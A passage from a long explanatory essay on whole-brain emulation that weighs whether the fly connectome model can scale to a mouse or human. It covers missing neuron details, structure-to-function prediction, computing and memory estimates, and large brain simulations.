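An emulation would not need every error fixed. The fly model that Eon used predicted many behaviours correctly even though more than half the detected synapses were missing from the connectome. If every connection loses about the same share of its synapses, modellers can compensate by making the rest stronger. Setting the fly model's single adjustable number, the strength of a synapse, would do this automatically.

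Connections with many synapses also survive random losses well. Suppose each synapse has a 45 per cent chance of appearing in the map, and modellers ignore connections with fewer than five mapped synapses. A connection that actually has 20 synapses would be kept about 98 per cent of the time, one with ten about half the time, and one with five only 2 per cent of the time. Random losses are more of a problem for a mouse, because neurons in mammalian cortex often connect through only one or a few synapses, and the cut-off used to clean up a fly map would delete most of those connections.

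Merges are usually more harmful than splits of the same size, because they let activity spread into circuits where it doesn't belong. They can also reverse a neuron's effect. Dorkenwald and colleagues combine the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses and assign the whole neuron one neurotransmitter. If the software merged an excitatory axon with a longer inhibitory one, the model could treat the excitatory synapses as inhibitory too. A few merges might not matter in a large network, but at one for every ten neurons, a mouse model would contain seven million.

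Some splits are serious too. Losing a twig removes only a few inputs, but a break near the cell body can cut off a neuron's entire output. In a fly, where a single pair of neurons may control a movement, that could remove a behaviour. A mouse has more neurons for each function, so it could probably tolerate losing some at random. It would cope less well if the software kept losing the same type, such as neurons with especially thin axons, because that would change the balance of activity throughout the brain.

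Researchers can often avoid these problems by choosing which cells to correct. For *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, people proofread all the neurons on the sending side of the connections under study, while software cleaned up the rest. An emulation needs the inputs and outputs of nearly every neuron, so its builders could not leave most of the brain only partly corrected. An upload would need still more care, because the weak connections that a cut-off removes may help distinguish one individual's brain from another's.

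## From a wiring diagram to working neurons

A connectome becomes a working model only when its neurons respond to their inputs roughly as real ones do. Wissner-Gross argues that the fly model already does this, so a mouse needs only a bigger version. He is right that the fly model's equations would run on a mouse connectome, but they also need numbers that no connectome contains. Rough guesses at those numbers were good enough in a few fly circuits that researchers already understood well, but the same guesses will probably do worse in a mouse.

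Eon hopes to replace the guesses by predicting how each neuron behaves from its anatomy and connections, an approach called structure-to-function prediction. The approach is promising, but nobody has shown that it works well enough for a whole brain.

### The argument from the fly

In his March post, Wissner-Gross wrote that if a fly brain can close the loop between sensing and moving in simulation, "the question for the mouse becomes one of scale, not of kind", according to ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026). Clark (2026), in *The First whole-brain emulation*, quotes another line from the post, which describes the simulated fly as "a copy of a biological brain". For the conclusion to follow, three things have to be true:

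1. The simulated fly behaved like a fly because of its wiring.
2. The details that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as how easily each neuron fires, either don't matter much or can be replaced with rough averages.
3. A mouse brain is similar enough that a mouse model can leave out the same details.

If all three hold, a mouse emulation needs only a bigger map and a bigger computer.

Eon's video is poor evidence that the wiring produced the behaviour, because ready-made controllers did the walking and grooming. Minnick and colleagues' untrained model is much better evidence, since their fly rarely found food once they had scrambled its connections. But the wiring contributed less than this result suggests. A hand-written rule turns the fly towards or away from a smell, and the connectome supplies a number that sets the direction and strength of the response. With the mushroom body disabled,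 the fly found none of the three food sources in one arena, but it found all three when the researchers fixed that number by hand at about its normal value.

The wiring explains some of what a fly does, in circuits for feeding, grooming and smell, but nobody has yet shown that it explains most of the fly's behavior.

### What one simulated neuron does

Shiu and colleagues use the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation for every neuron in the fly's brain:

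*dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *dv/dt* is how fast it is changing, *v₀* is the resting voltage (−52 millivolts), *g* is the recent input from other neurons, and *T* (20 milliseconds) sets how slowly the voltage responds. A second equation, *dg/dt = −g / τ*, makes the input fade, with *τ* set to 5 milliseconds.

1.8 milliseconds after an upstream neuron fires, *g* changes by *s × n × w*, where *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, *w* is the strength of one synapse (0.275 millivolts), and *s* is +1 if the upstream neuron excites and −1 if it inhibits. If *v* rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, *v* returns to −52 millivolts, and the neuron does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

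Suppose a resting neuron receives a single burst of input that raises *g* to *g₀*. After *t* milliseconds, its voltage is:

*v = v₀ + (g₀/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))*

The voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 0.16 × *g₀* above rest. The neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire, which takes about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once.

Suppose this neuron receives input from three others. Neuron A excites it through 100 synapses, B excites it through 80, and C inhibits it through 40.

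| Which neighbours fire | Change in *g* | Highest voltage | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | +27.5 mV | −47.7 mV | No |
| A and B together | +49.5 mV | Reaches −45 mV after 5.4 ms | Yes |
| A, then B 20 ms later | +27.5 mV, then +22 mV | −46.3 mV | No |
| A, B and C together | +38.5 mV | −45.9 mV | No |

Even this simple neuron is sensitive to timing, inhibition and the numbers in the equations. If the wiring were the same but each synapse were 30 per cent weaker, A and B firing together would raise the voltage only to −46.5 millivolts, and the neuron would not fire.

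### What the connectome supplies

Only some of the numbers in these equations come from the connectome. For the fly model, the division looks like this:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who connects to whom | 127,400 neurons | Connectome |
| Synapses per connection, *n* | Different for each pair | Connectome |
| Excites or inhibits, *s* | +1 or −1 | Software's prediction from the images, plus an assumption about glutamate |
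| Resting voltage and firing threshold | −52 and −45 mV | Earlier fly models and recordings |
| Time constants, *T* and *τ* | 20 and 5 ms | Earlier fly models and recordings |
| Delay, and pause after firing | 1.8 and 2.2 ms | Earlier fly models and recordings |
| Strength of one synapse, *w* | 0.275 mV | Tuned to a fly's response to sugar |
| Firing without any input | None | Assumed |

The exact strength chosen for the synapses was not critical for the behaviours Shiu and colleagues tested. Originally, 91 per cent of the model's predictions were right. This fell to 85 per cent when they made every synapse 30 per cent weaker and adjusted the sensory input, and to 88 per cent when they made every synapse 30 per cent stronger.

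Whether a neuron excites or inhibits matters more. About 24 per cent of the fly's neurons are predicted to release glutamate, which can do either in a fly. Shiu and colleagues assumed it always inhibits. When they instead assumed it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate in their largest experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

The predictions can also be wrong. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, software labelled a pair of large inhibitory neurons as excitatory. These neurons make nearly 23,000 synapses onto the cells that encode smells, and in a real fly they keep those cells' activity low. Correcting the label did not bring the activity down to realistic levels, because another group of synapses was far too strong.

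Shiu and colleagues changed each setting for all neurons at once, so their checks do not show what happens when neurons differ from one another. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, looked at this more closely in a model of the mushroom body learning 60 odours. Liu tried 200 combinations of seven unmeasured quantities and compared the real wiring with a version that had output connections swapped between cell types.

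With settings chosen to make the real wiring work, the model with that wiring remembered odours better than the swapped version, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was the same when each version had its own best settings. But when Liu allowed only settings that fit recordings from real flies, the model with the real wiring scored 0.09 lower than the swapped version. The result depended on what share of the cells responding to an odour belonged to one particular type. Recordings suggest about 44 per cent, and at that value the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Real flies can learn odours, so something else in the model must be wrong.

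Other results held whatever settings Liu used. The fly's internal compass, for example, needed its real wiring to keep track of a direction. So rough averages are good enough for some circuits but not for others, and modellers can't tell which from the wiring diagram alone.

### What the model leaves out

The equations above add up all of a neuron's inputs at a single point. In a real neuron, inputs arrive on branching dendrites, and their effect depends on where they land and what is happening nearby. A dendrite can also produce a plateau potential, a sustained rise in voltage. *Inferring 3D dendritic voltage from 2D voltage movies* (Antin, 2025) describes these events as critical to computation and plasticity. *Ultrasensitive voltage imaging reveals distinct electrical microdomains in neurons* presents a new sensor for measuring voltages inside single neurons of living flies and mice, which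 had been very hard to do. A connectome contains the shapes of the dendrites, so modellers could include them with more computing power, but they would still need to know which ion channels (the pores that let current through the membrane) each branch has.

The fly model also treats all neurons as the same kind of cell, although the male fly's nervous system has more than 11,000 types. Some fly neurons do not fire spikes. Their output changes gradually with their voltage, which a model that only counts spikes cannot represent.

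Gap junctions are direct electrical links between neurons, and Shiu and colleagues could not identify them in the electron microscope images. A fly's emergency take-off depends on them. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers the jump, but its ordinary synapses supply only 0.5 per cent of the input to the motor neuron it controls. In the simulation by Minnick and colleagues, the signal did not get past this connection until they added an artificial one on each side, which brought the total to the equivalent of at least 104 synapses per side.

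Real brains are always active, so one neuron can have an effect by inhibiting another. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a live fly extend its proboscis. Shiu and colleagues think this is because Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, which normally holds back feeding. In their model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing.

Adding random background activity is not a complete fix for this problem. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random input about twice a second, the steering neurons acted more as they do in real flies, but the feeding neuron's response to sugar fell so low that it no longer passed their test.

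Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often across a wide area and for much longer than a single signal lasts. Shiu and colleagues found a likely example in a neuron type called Usnea. Silencing Usnea strongly reduces feeding in live flies, but the model predicted no effect. They suspected that Usnea works by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act at a distance. When they switched off, in Usnea alone, a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, feeding fell as it had when they silenced Usnea.

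Hormones and other internal states cause a similar problem. Eon Systems acknowledges that a fly's response to the same stimulus depends on whether it is hungry, aroused, recently mated or about to lay eggs. A model with one fixed set of numbers can represent a fly in only one state, and Eon's model cannot become full after eating.

Minnick and colleagues found that modellers cannot simply add plasticity at the end, once everything else works, because a learning rule can turn a small mistake in the model's activity into a lasting mistake in its connections. They gave their simulated fly a rule that weakens certain synapses when a punishment signal arrives while the smell cells are active. In the unadjusted model, two thirds of these cells were active even when there was no smell, so punishment alone taught the fly to avoid an odour it had not smelled during training. After they reduced the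 strength of one class of synapse, the fly learned to avoid the odour only if it came with the punishment.

### Why these gaps may matter more in a mouse

A mouse brain contains the same basic parts as a fly's: neurons that fire, synapses that excite or inhibit, and chemicals that modify both. In this sense, Wissner-Gross is right that the two do not differ in kind. But as Mineault points out, learning matters much more in a mammal's cortex than in a fly's brain.

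This makes a frozen model much less useful. A fly can still groom and feed without learning. A mouse might still have its reflexes, but it could not remember which arm of a maze it had just visited or get used to a new cage.

Synapse counts are also less informative in a mouse than in a fly. In a fly, many important connections have dozens of synapses, so differences between individual synapses tend to average out. In the mouse cortex, neurons often connect through only one or a few. If the strengths of individual synapses varied independently, with a standard deviation as large as the average, an estimate of a connection's strength based on its synapse count would typically be off by 22 per cent for a connection with 20 synapses, but by 100 per cent for a connection with one. Some of the differences missing from the estimate would be things that the mouse had learned.

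Modellers could better estimate the strength of each synapse by using its size and the proteins in it, which expansion microscopy can show. But researchers still have to work out how to convert those measurements into strengths.

Fly researchers have also collected decades of results to check a model against, and most apply to any fly. For a mouse, some of the most important facts would be specific to the individual, and researchers would have to record them before it died. Computing power is the easiest part of the problem to scale, but the Allen Institute says that even with vastly more of it, scientists would still have to infer what some neurons in the human brain do from their connections and the molecules they release.

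### The worm with 302 neurons

*C. elegans* is a good test of whether scale is the main obstacle, because the worm has only 302 neurons. A fly has about 460 times as many. White, Southgate, Thomson and Brenner published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. If a wiring diagram and a computer were enough, somebody should have emulated the worm long ago.

Modellers can now reproduce some of the worm's behaviour. BAAIWorm, one of the most detailed models, connects realistically branched neurons to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, describes it as a model of one type of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the worm's nervous system. OpenWorm, the project that inspired BAAIWorm, has been trying to simulate the whole animal.

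*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) shows that researchers can also use recordings of a worm's neurons to predict how it will move. But each experiment records only some of the neurons, so the model relies on a large simplification, that each neuron's activity is independent of the others' once the worm's behaviour is known. This works well for predicting movement, but it doesn't explain how the neurons work together to produce it.

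Modellers cannot use the wiring to predict reliably how signals will spread. Randi and colleagues tested this by stimulating individual neurons and recording how others responded. Their published measurements cover 188 neurons in the worm's head and about 23,000 combinations of a stimulated and a responding neuron, according to *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026). That is about two thirds of the possible combinations. The wiring alone did not predict the responses well, which Shiu and colleagues take as evidence that signals travelling outside synapses are important. Their own model leaves these signals out.

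The worm is an imperfect guide to larger brains. Modellers often represent its neurons with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so the fly's equations do not carry over directly. Because the worm has so few neurons, a mistake in one can also matter a great deal. Measurements on the scale of Randi and colleagues' are recent, so scientists lacked some of what they needed for most of the past 40 years.

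The fly model arguably works better than the worm models, even though it has hundreds of times as many neurons and treats them all more crudely. This is some reason for optimism, since it suggests that larger brains are not always harder to model, but it does not support the argument that only scale remains. Modellers made faster progress with the fly even though the worm has a smaller brain and was mapped earlier, so something other than scale made the difference.

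### Reasons for optimism

It was not obvious that such a simple fly model would work. Researchers already knew of ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond, and that eight of them could activate the feeding neuron. Shiu and colleagues then used it to predict which neurons a fly needs to respond to water. The predictions were correct for five of the six neurons predicted to be necessary and four of the five predicted to be unnecessary.

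Andregg concludes that the architecture of a brain holds much of the important information, and that this is very good news for emulation. His conclusion is reasonable for circuits like these. The results from Minnick and colleagues also suggest when wiring is likely to be enough. In their model, a pathway usually worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the target neuron's input and failed if it supplied 0.03 per cent or less. These thresholds depend on the model's settings, but a similar rule could help modellers decide which parts of a mouse brain need more measurements.

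Wiring can also suggest what unfamiliar neurons are for. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections of six types of fly neuron to predict that they help the fly see shapes by responding to the angle of lines and edges. Other researchers can test this prediction by recording from the neurons.

Modellers can also find the missing numbers by training the network. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the measured wiring and trained 734 other numbers until the network could detect motion. The training used no recordings of real neurons, but the network's activity matched recordings from dozens of experiments. This is probably the best evidence that modellers can recover some of what a connectome leaves out.

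Training a network on a task does not always recover the right answer, though. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their network. Liu points out that two groups of these versions performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316, even though one type of motion-sensing neuron preferred opposite directions in the two groups. At least one group must have had that neuron wrong, and it was impossible to tell which from performance on the task. Training a whole mouse brain this way would be even harder, because no single task involves all of it.

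Recordings could settle such questions. To train a structure-to-function model, researchers would:

1. record the activity of neurons in living tissue
2. preserve and image the same tissue, and match each recorded neuron to its anatomy
3. train a model to predict the recorded activity from each neuron's shape, connections and proteins
4. apply the model to neurons that nobody has recorded

The last step would make this approach useful for a mouse, since nobody can record all 70 million of its neurons. Eon is collecting both maps and recordings, including voltage recordings, according to Startbase. The MICrONS project has already published a data set of this kind, having recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then imaged the same cubic millimetre.

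Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that researchers working with those data found a close relationship between activity and anatomy. They trained a digital twin of one mouse's visual cortex on recordings of neural activity. The twin could then predict the types and locations of thousands of neurons and the connections between them, and the researchers checked these predictions against the electron microscope images. This is encouraging, but Eon needs to do the reverse and predict activity from anatomy. Two neurons of the same type can respond differently, so a neuron's type may not be enough to predict its activity, even if its activity reveals its type.

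Recordings alone also can't establish that one neuron drives another. If two neurons often fire together, the first may be driving the second, or an unrecorded third neuron may be driving both. Researchers can distinguish these cases by stimulating the first neuron and seeing whether the second responds. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes combining these experiments with a connectome, which rules out most of the possible connections in advance, to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the others. Eon would probably need stimulation experiments as well as recordings, at least for the types of neuron whose anatomy is hardest to interpret.

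### Eon's 70 per cent

Eon Systems gives "70% accuracy" for predicting neurons' firing patterns from anatomy alone in an undated draft of its home page. The number does not seem to appear on Eon's website, and the draft does not explain what the number measures, so it is not evidence that Eon has solved any particular part of the problem.

How good 70 per cent is depends on how Eon defines it. If it is the share of moments at which the model correctly predicts whether a neuron is firing, it could be worthless, because always predicting silence would score 90 per cent for a neuron that is silent 90 per cent of the time. If Eon means a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and recorded activity, the model would account for about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49), which would be impressive for a method that uses only anatomy.

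Which neurons Eon tested also matters, because predicting the activity of new neurons in a mouse the model has trained on is much easier than predicting activity in a mouse it has never seen. A useful result would cover several brain areas and compare the model with a simple alternative, such as predicting that each neuron will show the average response for its type.

### A data problem or a science problem

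According to the same draft, the path from 70 per cent to an emulation is "a data problem, not a science problem", and every extra hour of voltage recordings improves the model. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's description of the gap as "the hardest open question in neuroscience". In its more careful published post, Eon writes that reproducing a wide range of behaviour will probably require additional learning, more assumptions from outside the connectome, better connections to the body and more recordings of neurons.

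Hayworth is much more pessimistic. He thinks a true upload of even a fly is probably years to decades away, and that a human upload could take many decades or perhaps centuries. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, researchers would have to guide a glass electrode into one neuron at a time to learn how each type turns its inputs into outputs, then build models, test them and start again when they fail.

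Their disagreement is partly about how to collect data. The catalogue of neurons and synapses that Hayworth wants is itself a very large dataset. If researchers needed ten good electrode recordings for each of the male fly's 11,710 neuron types, one laboratory making five every working day would take about 94 years, and 20 laboratories would take less than five. Those recordings would cover only the neurons' electrical behaviour, so researchers would still have to measure the synapses and the effects of neuromodulators. If Eon can predict most of these properties from images, it could skip much of this work.

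More data will help only if the images contain the necessary information. Electron microscope images do not reliably show gap junctions, and a preserved brain may not show which hormones were active a few hours earlier. Nobody knows how much of this an emulation needs, so deciding which details to measure is an unsolved scientific problem.

Eon could provide useful evidence by publishing how its model's accuracy changes as it adds recordings, tested each time on animals not used for training. If accuracy kept rising steadily, Eon would have a good case that it mainly needs more data. If accuracy levelled off well below what an emulation requires, Eon would probably have to measure something else.

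## The computing power needed

Computing power is probably the easiest part of Eon's plan to buy. With the simple neuron model used for the fly, emulating a mouse brain would take about 20 of the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI companies use, and a human brain emulation would run in a large AI data centre. More detailed neuron models could multiply the computing power needed for a human brain by 100,000 or more. No team appears to have run a model with as many neurons as a human brain at the speed of a living brain.

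### Estimating the load

A computer running the fly model does two kinds of work. It updates every neuron's voltage at short, regular intervals, and each time a neuron fires, it passes the signal on through that neuron's synapses. The total load is:

*operations per second = (neurons × updates per second × operations per update) + (synapses × average firing rate × operations per synaptic event)*

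The estimates below assume:

- 10,000 updates per second, or one every 0.1 milliseconds
- 10 operations per update, roughly what the fly model's two equations and its firing threshold require
- an average of three spikes per second from each neuron
- two operations per synaptic event, to find the receiving neuron and add the synapse's strength to its input
- 8 bytes of memory per synapse

The firing rate is close to the 3.2 spikes per second in a standard model of a small patch of cortex, based on spike counts reported in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026). Eight bytes is 64 bits. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, which leaves 27 for the synapse's strength and delay.

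| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | 230 billion | 100–170 trillion |
| Operations per second, neurons | 14 billion | 7 trillion | 8,600 trillion |
| Operations per second, synapses | 0.3 billion | 1.4 trillion | 600–1,000 trillion |
| Total operations per second | 14 billion | 8.4 trillion | 9,200–9,600 trillion |
| Memory | 0.4 gigabytes | 1.8 terabytes | 800–1,400 terabytes |

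A laptop can easily run the fly brain emulation. Emulating a human brain would take a little over 9 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), assuming neurons fire three times a second. If they fired ten times a second, the total would rise only to 11 or 12 petaflops.

Schons gives similar figures for memory, 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse and 1,000 to 3,000 for a human. But his processing estimates are about a thousand times higher, at 5 to 10 petaflops for the mouse and 10 exaflops for the human. This is probably because many programs update every synapse at every step, whether or not a signal has arrived. Performing three operations on each of 230 billion synapses 10,000 times a second would take about 7 petaflops, which is in the middle of his range for the mouse. He estimates that the simplest models would need about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human.

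These figures cover running a finished model, but finding the right settings requires running it many times. Trying 1,000 combinations of settings for a simulated hour each, at the speed of a living brain, would take 20,000 GPU-hours for a mouse. For a human, it would occupy all 20,000 GPUs for six weeks.

### Why moving data sets the speed

A model runs in real time if it takes one second to compute one second of brain activity. A laptop can do far more than 14 billion operations per second, so it should run the fly model faster than real time. But *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) reports that Brian 2, the software behind the 2024 fly model, takes 4.4 to 14 seconds to compute one second of activity.

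Most of that time probably goes on fetching data. When a neuron fires, the computer looks up each of its synapses and finds the neurons they lead to, whose data is scattered across memory. Each lookup is followed by a single addition, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

Ye got the male fly's brain and nerve cord to run in real time on one cheap chip by reducing these transfers. Reading and rewriting the state of 166,700 neurons 10,000 times a second would have meant moving 17 gigabytes a second, almost seven times what the chip's external memory could deliver. Ye therefore compressed each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24 so that all of them fitted on the chip itself. Ye also queued one record for each spike instead of one for each connection it would travel along, since a neuron can have more than 11,000 connections. A simulated second then took 0.87 seconds on average,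 but 1.08 seconds when a very bright image made more neurons fire. The compression hardly changed the neurons' firing rates, but only 42 per cent of individual spikes still matched exactly.

Larger models have to share the work between chips, which adds another delay. The chips go through the same four stages over and over:

1. Each chip updates its own neurons and notes which ones fired.
2. It packs those spikes into a message.
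3. The chips exchange messages.
4. Each chip delivers the incoming spikes to its own neurons.

A chip can work alone only for as long as the shortest synaptic delay. After that, it needs data on the activity of neurons on the other chips.

Schöfmann and colleagues hold the speed record for simulating the standard patch of cortex, which has 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Their simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips that keep memory right beside each processing core. It ran only 15.6 times faster than real time on eight chips, because the extra communication took more time than the extra processors saved. Updating neurons accounts for about 80 per cent of the arithmetic in this model, by the formula above, yet it took less time than any other stage.

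The problem is worse on a supercomputer. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a model the size of a human brain on 18,432 nodes (separate computers linked by a network) of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The simulation sustained 24.4 petaflops, about 1 per cent of those nodes' peak. Messages averaged 357 bytes, and network links usually reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes.

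In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that memory was growing faster than the speed at which computers could read it, and suggested that emulations might need many processors, each with its own memory. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of the links between chips has grown by a factor of only 1.4.

### How the estimate grows with detail

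The fly model treats each neuron as a single point, while more detailed models divide it into compartments with their own voltages and ion channels. The standard Hodgkin–Huxley equations take about 1,200 operations per compartment for each simulated millisecond. With five compartments per neuron, a human brain would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for its neurons alone. With 200 compartments it would need 2 × 10¹⁹, and with 10,000 about 10²¹.

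The table puts these figures beside the 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second, 2008 | Memory in terabytes, 2008 | Operations per second, newer estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | – |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 10¹⁶ by the formula above; 10¹⁹ from Schons |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 10²¹, depending on compartments |
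| Chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1 million | – |
| Proteins in each compartment | 10²⁶ | 10 million | – |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100 million | – |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1 billion | – |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | – |

The 2008 estimates grow by 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from the top row to the bottom. Most modellers work in the second and third rows, where the old and new estimates together still span six orders of magnitude, from 10¹⁶ to 10²². Some of that spread arises because the roadmap assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, six to ten times the number used here. Its inputs for spiking neurons also seem to multiply to 10¹⁹, which would match Schons, rather than the printed 10¹⁸.

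Sandberg and Bostrom also collected other people's estimates. The lowest, about 10¹² operations per second, came from scaling up an estimate for the retina. The highest, 10²⁸, came from assuming that the brain computes with microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside its cells. The disagreement is mostly about which parts of a cell matter, so building faster computers won't resolve it.

The roadmap made two forecasts of when $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for its spiking model. The more optimistic one, 2019, was too early, as supercomputers of that speed cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the 2020s. The cautious one, 2042, was based on ordinary computers and still looks reasonable. For a model that includes electrical activity inside each neuron, the two forecasts were 2033 and 2068.

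Simulating learning would double the memory needed, to between 1,600 and 2,700 terabytes for a human, if each synapse had to store two more four-byte numbers to track its recent activity. Adding compartments or proteins would increase memory much more.

### The largest simulations so far

The most detailed large simulation is a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions, according to the Allen Institute, which worked on it with Japanese researchers. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. One simulated second took up to 32 seconds to compute, GeekWire reported in November 2025. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called this speed impressive because models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

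The whole mouse brain has seven times as many neurons. If the computing time grew in proportion, a simulated second would take nearly four minutes on the same machine. Arkhipov thinks a monkey brain of six billion neurons could fit on Fugaku, but with the same scaling, each simulated second would take more than five hours.

The first models with as many neurons as a human brain used much simpler cells. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. Schons writes that five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate, or 1/120 of real speed. He attributes the slowdown mainly to communication between the GPUs. To make the model fit, the team had reduced the average neuron to about 600 synapses, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

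In September 2026, Feng and colleagues restored the missing synapses with a model of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The model needed about 2,700 terabytes of memory, or at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes. The main part of the run took about 50 minutes. They do not appear to say how much brain activity this covered, so its speed relative to real time is unknown.

A German team is preparing a similar run on Europe's supercomputer JUPITER. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes a method in which each process builds its own part of the network. Futurism reported that the team, led by Markus Diesmann at the Jülich research centre, had shown its network could scale to the 20 billion neurons of the human cortex. Future Timeline (2026) says only that JUPITER "could support" a model of this size, and the team does not appear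 to have published a full run.

| Simulation | Neurons | Machine time per simulated second | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex, four chips | 77,000 | 0.044 seconds | Random, using statistics from rats and cats |
| Fly brain and nerve cord, one chip | 166,700 | 0.87 seconds | Connectome of one fly |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | Almost 10 million | Up to 32 seconds | Databases of cell types and connections |
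| Human scale, Fudan | 86 billion | 120 seconds | MRI scan of one person, plus guesses |
| Human scale, LineShine | 86 billion | Not reported | MRI, with random connections |

Only the fly model has measured wiring. An MRI scan shows the main bundles of fibres but not individual synapses. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks, used scans to estimate how strongly the blocks connect, and had the computer choose individual connections at random. An average block of cortex contained almost 900,000 neurons. The Fudan model used a scan of one author's brain, but it could not hold his memories, because at that resolution two people with very different memories could have nearly identical scans.

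Random wiring is also much easier to store. In a smaller test, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original by not storing synapses. Whenever a neuron fired, the computer regenerated its connections from the same random seed, so they came out the same every time. This can't work for an upload, because no formula will regenerate a particular person's connections. The computer has to store each one, along with any changes that learning makes to it.

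Arkhipov gave a similar warning about the mouse cortex, saying that a simulation can run on a supercomputer without being complete or accurate. His model lacks plasticity and the effects of neuromodulators, and it only roughly approximates sensory input. He said adding these properly would take much more data than anyone has.

### Could an upload run faster than real time?

Andregg wrote in March that an upload "can run faster than real time and keep up with AI", because transistors are "a billion times faster than neurons". He is right that this is possible in principle, and researchers have already done it with a fly model. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes running the model on Intel chips designed to work more like a brain. Ye notes that on 12 of these chips, a simulated second took between 0.054 and 5.8 seconds, depending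 on how active the neurons were. The simulation's speed therefore ranged from about 18 times faster than a living fly to almost six times slower.

Transistor speed is a poor guide to the speed of an upload, though. A brain's neurons all work at once, each with its own machinery. In Schons's estimate for a human, each GPU has to handle 4.3 million neurons and at least five billion synapses, so most of the transistors' speed advantage is used up on work that the brain does in parallel.

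AI data centres appear to have enough computing power and memory for a human brain model, but their theoretical peak speed is for multiplying large blocks of numbers, an operation common in AI models but rare in brain models. Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Tennessee in 2024, started with 100,000 GPUs and a theoretical peak of about 100 exaflops, ten times Schons's figure for a human brain with simple neurons. The GPUs had about 8,000 terabytes of fast memory, several times what the model would need.

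Two rough estimates suggest that such a data centre would still be too slow with today's methods. If it ran at 1 per cent of its peak speed, as LineShine did, it would provide one exaflop, a tenth of what Schons estimates a real-time simulation needs. If the Fudan model's speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, 100,000 GPUs would take about 17 seconds to simulate one second. Newer chips, larger data centres and programs that update synapses only when signals arrive could plausibly make up this 10- to 20-fold shortfall. Simulating 200 compartments per neuron would roughly double it.

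Going much faster than real time would be harder, because messages take time to travel. On LineShine, a message takes about a microsecond to cross one link. If the chips had to exchange spikes after every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, the model could never run more than about 93 times faster than real time, even if the calculations took no time. If signals between chips had longer delays, such as the fly model's 1.8 milliseconds, the limit would rise to about 1,700 times, still far below a billion.

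The chips behind the 22.7-times record would not scale easily to a human brain either. They are fast because the whole model fits in the memory beside their cores, but four of them hold only 300 million synapses. Emulating a human brain would take at least 1.3 million such chips, and going from four to eight slowed the model down. At the energy per synaptic event that Schöfmann and colleagues measured, the emulation would draw four to seven megawatts in real time, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. At 100 times real speed, the modelling community's current goal, it would draw 400 to 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station.

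By the same calculation, emulating a mouse brain in real time would take about 3,000 chips and 10 kilowatts. Eon would have good reason to run this emulation faster than real time, because learning takes hours or days. A simulated day would take more than a month at Fugaku's speed, but 2.4 hours at ten times real time.

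## How to test whether an emulation has succeeded

The best evidence that a company had emulated a particular mouse would be that the emulation had a memory only that mouse had. A video of a virtual mouse behaving normally would be the weakest evidence, because software with no brain data can produce one. Several useful tests provide evidence of intermediate strength, but researchers have not agreed on which of them an emulation must pass.

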